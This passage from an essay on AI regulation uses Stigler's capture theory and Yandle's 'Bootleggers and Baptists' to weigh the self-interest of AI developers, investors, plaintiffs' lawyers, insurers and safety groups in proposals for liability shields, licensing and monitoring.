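OpenAI may also have wanted to look responsible while officials were investigating it. Even so, monitoring during tests is a sensible response to the missed warnings of May and June. Unless it came with a safe harbour, the proposal would also increase OpenAI's own legal risk, because victims could cite a breach as evidence of negligence.

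### Capture and honest agreement

Critics of the industry's proposals often rely on George Stigler's article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Stigler argued that industries seek four main benefits from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, control over substitutes and complements, and help in fixing prices. A liability shield works like a subsidy at victims' expense, and a costly licence can keep out new competitors. The antitrust request is closest to help in fixing prices, because an agreement to limit improvements can have much the same effect as an agreement to limit output.

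Stigler also tried to test the theory by comparing the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers relied heavily on trucks and where trucks threatened railways less. Researchers could compare AI bills in the same way, though they would need more than six chatbot bills to settle the question. The case for capture would be stronger if clauses that favour companies appeared mainly in states where those companies lobbied, after allowing for which party controls the legislature.

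In "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained why a rule can have both selfish and sincere supporters. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. In AI, safety groups would be the Baptists, and a developer that can afford compliance would be the bootlegger. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this kind of charge against Amodei, arguing that safety rules, including restrictions on openly available models, would protect established companies.

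Yandle's theory predicts the same coalition whether a rule is good or bad, so the coalition alone doesn't show which it is. The details of the rule's text are better evidence. In the 1970s, American environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal both supported rules that made new power plants install scrubbers. The rules applied even to plants burning low-sulphur coal, which could have met a simple emissions limit more cheaply. Including those plants helped the high-sulphur producers but did little to reduce air pollution.

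A similar test for AI is whether a clause helps its sponsor without serving the stated purpose. The chatbot bills' exemption for chatbots inside other services does badly on this test, because a child faces much the same risk from those as from a standalone chatbot. Monitoring requirements for large developers do better. It also helps to check whether a company supports a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, or keeps supporting a bill after legislators remove the clause it wanted. Private drafts can also differ from public proposals, as Anthropic's did on licences for evaluators.

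Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Both facts are good reasons to let somebody else set the pace, though neither shows that the pace is safe.

### Self-interest on every side

A sponsor's motive is a reason to read a bill carefully, but it doesn't show what the bill would do. American car insurers spent years pressing for airbags and automatic seat belts because fewer injuries meant fewer claims to pay, but the devices also saved lives. When the Reagan administration cancelled the requirement for them, State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not justified the cancellation.

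Opponents of new law have financial interests too. A developer that expects few victims to prove negligence saves money if legislatures leave the law alone, and so do its investors. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, a venture investor, warns that companies would wait in long queues at an approval agency, which he compares to the American offices that issue driving licences. Delay is a real drawback of licensing, but it would also hurt the companies that venture firms own. Anyone who counts Anthropic's motives against its proposals should therefore count investors' motives against the status quo.

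Lawyers who represent victims gain from keeping lawsuits possible. They commonly take about a third of what a client recovers, so the hospital's $10 million claim over its deleted records might earn a firm $3.3 million. Immunity would eliminate that fee. The Consumer Attorneys of California had this financial interest when they opposed the liability shield in SB 813, but their clients also stood to lose the remaining two-thirds.

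Insurers don't fit clearly on either side. They pay many of the judgments, so damages caps save them money, but compulsory insurance of the kind Weil proposes would bring them customers.

Safety groups have less obvious financial interests, though some depend on donors whose interests are clearer. Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of AI safety work, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Public First Action received $20 million from the company. Several safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft within days of the leak, though such funding might make these groups reluctant to criticise the company.

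The balance of influence may shift in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to pass AI legislation, although the White House may resist. Companies that opposed federal rules while Republicans controlled Congress may prefer a weak federal law to a strong one, especially if it overrides existing state laws.
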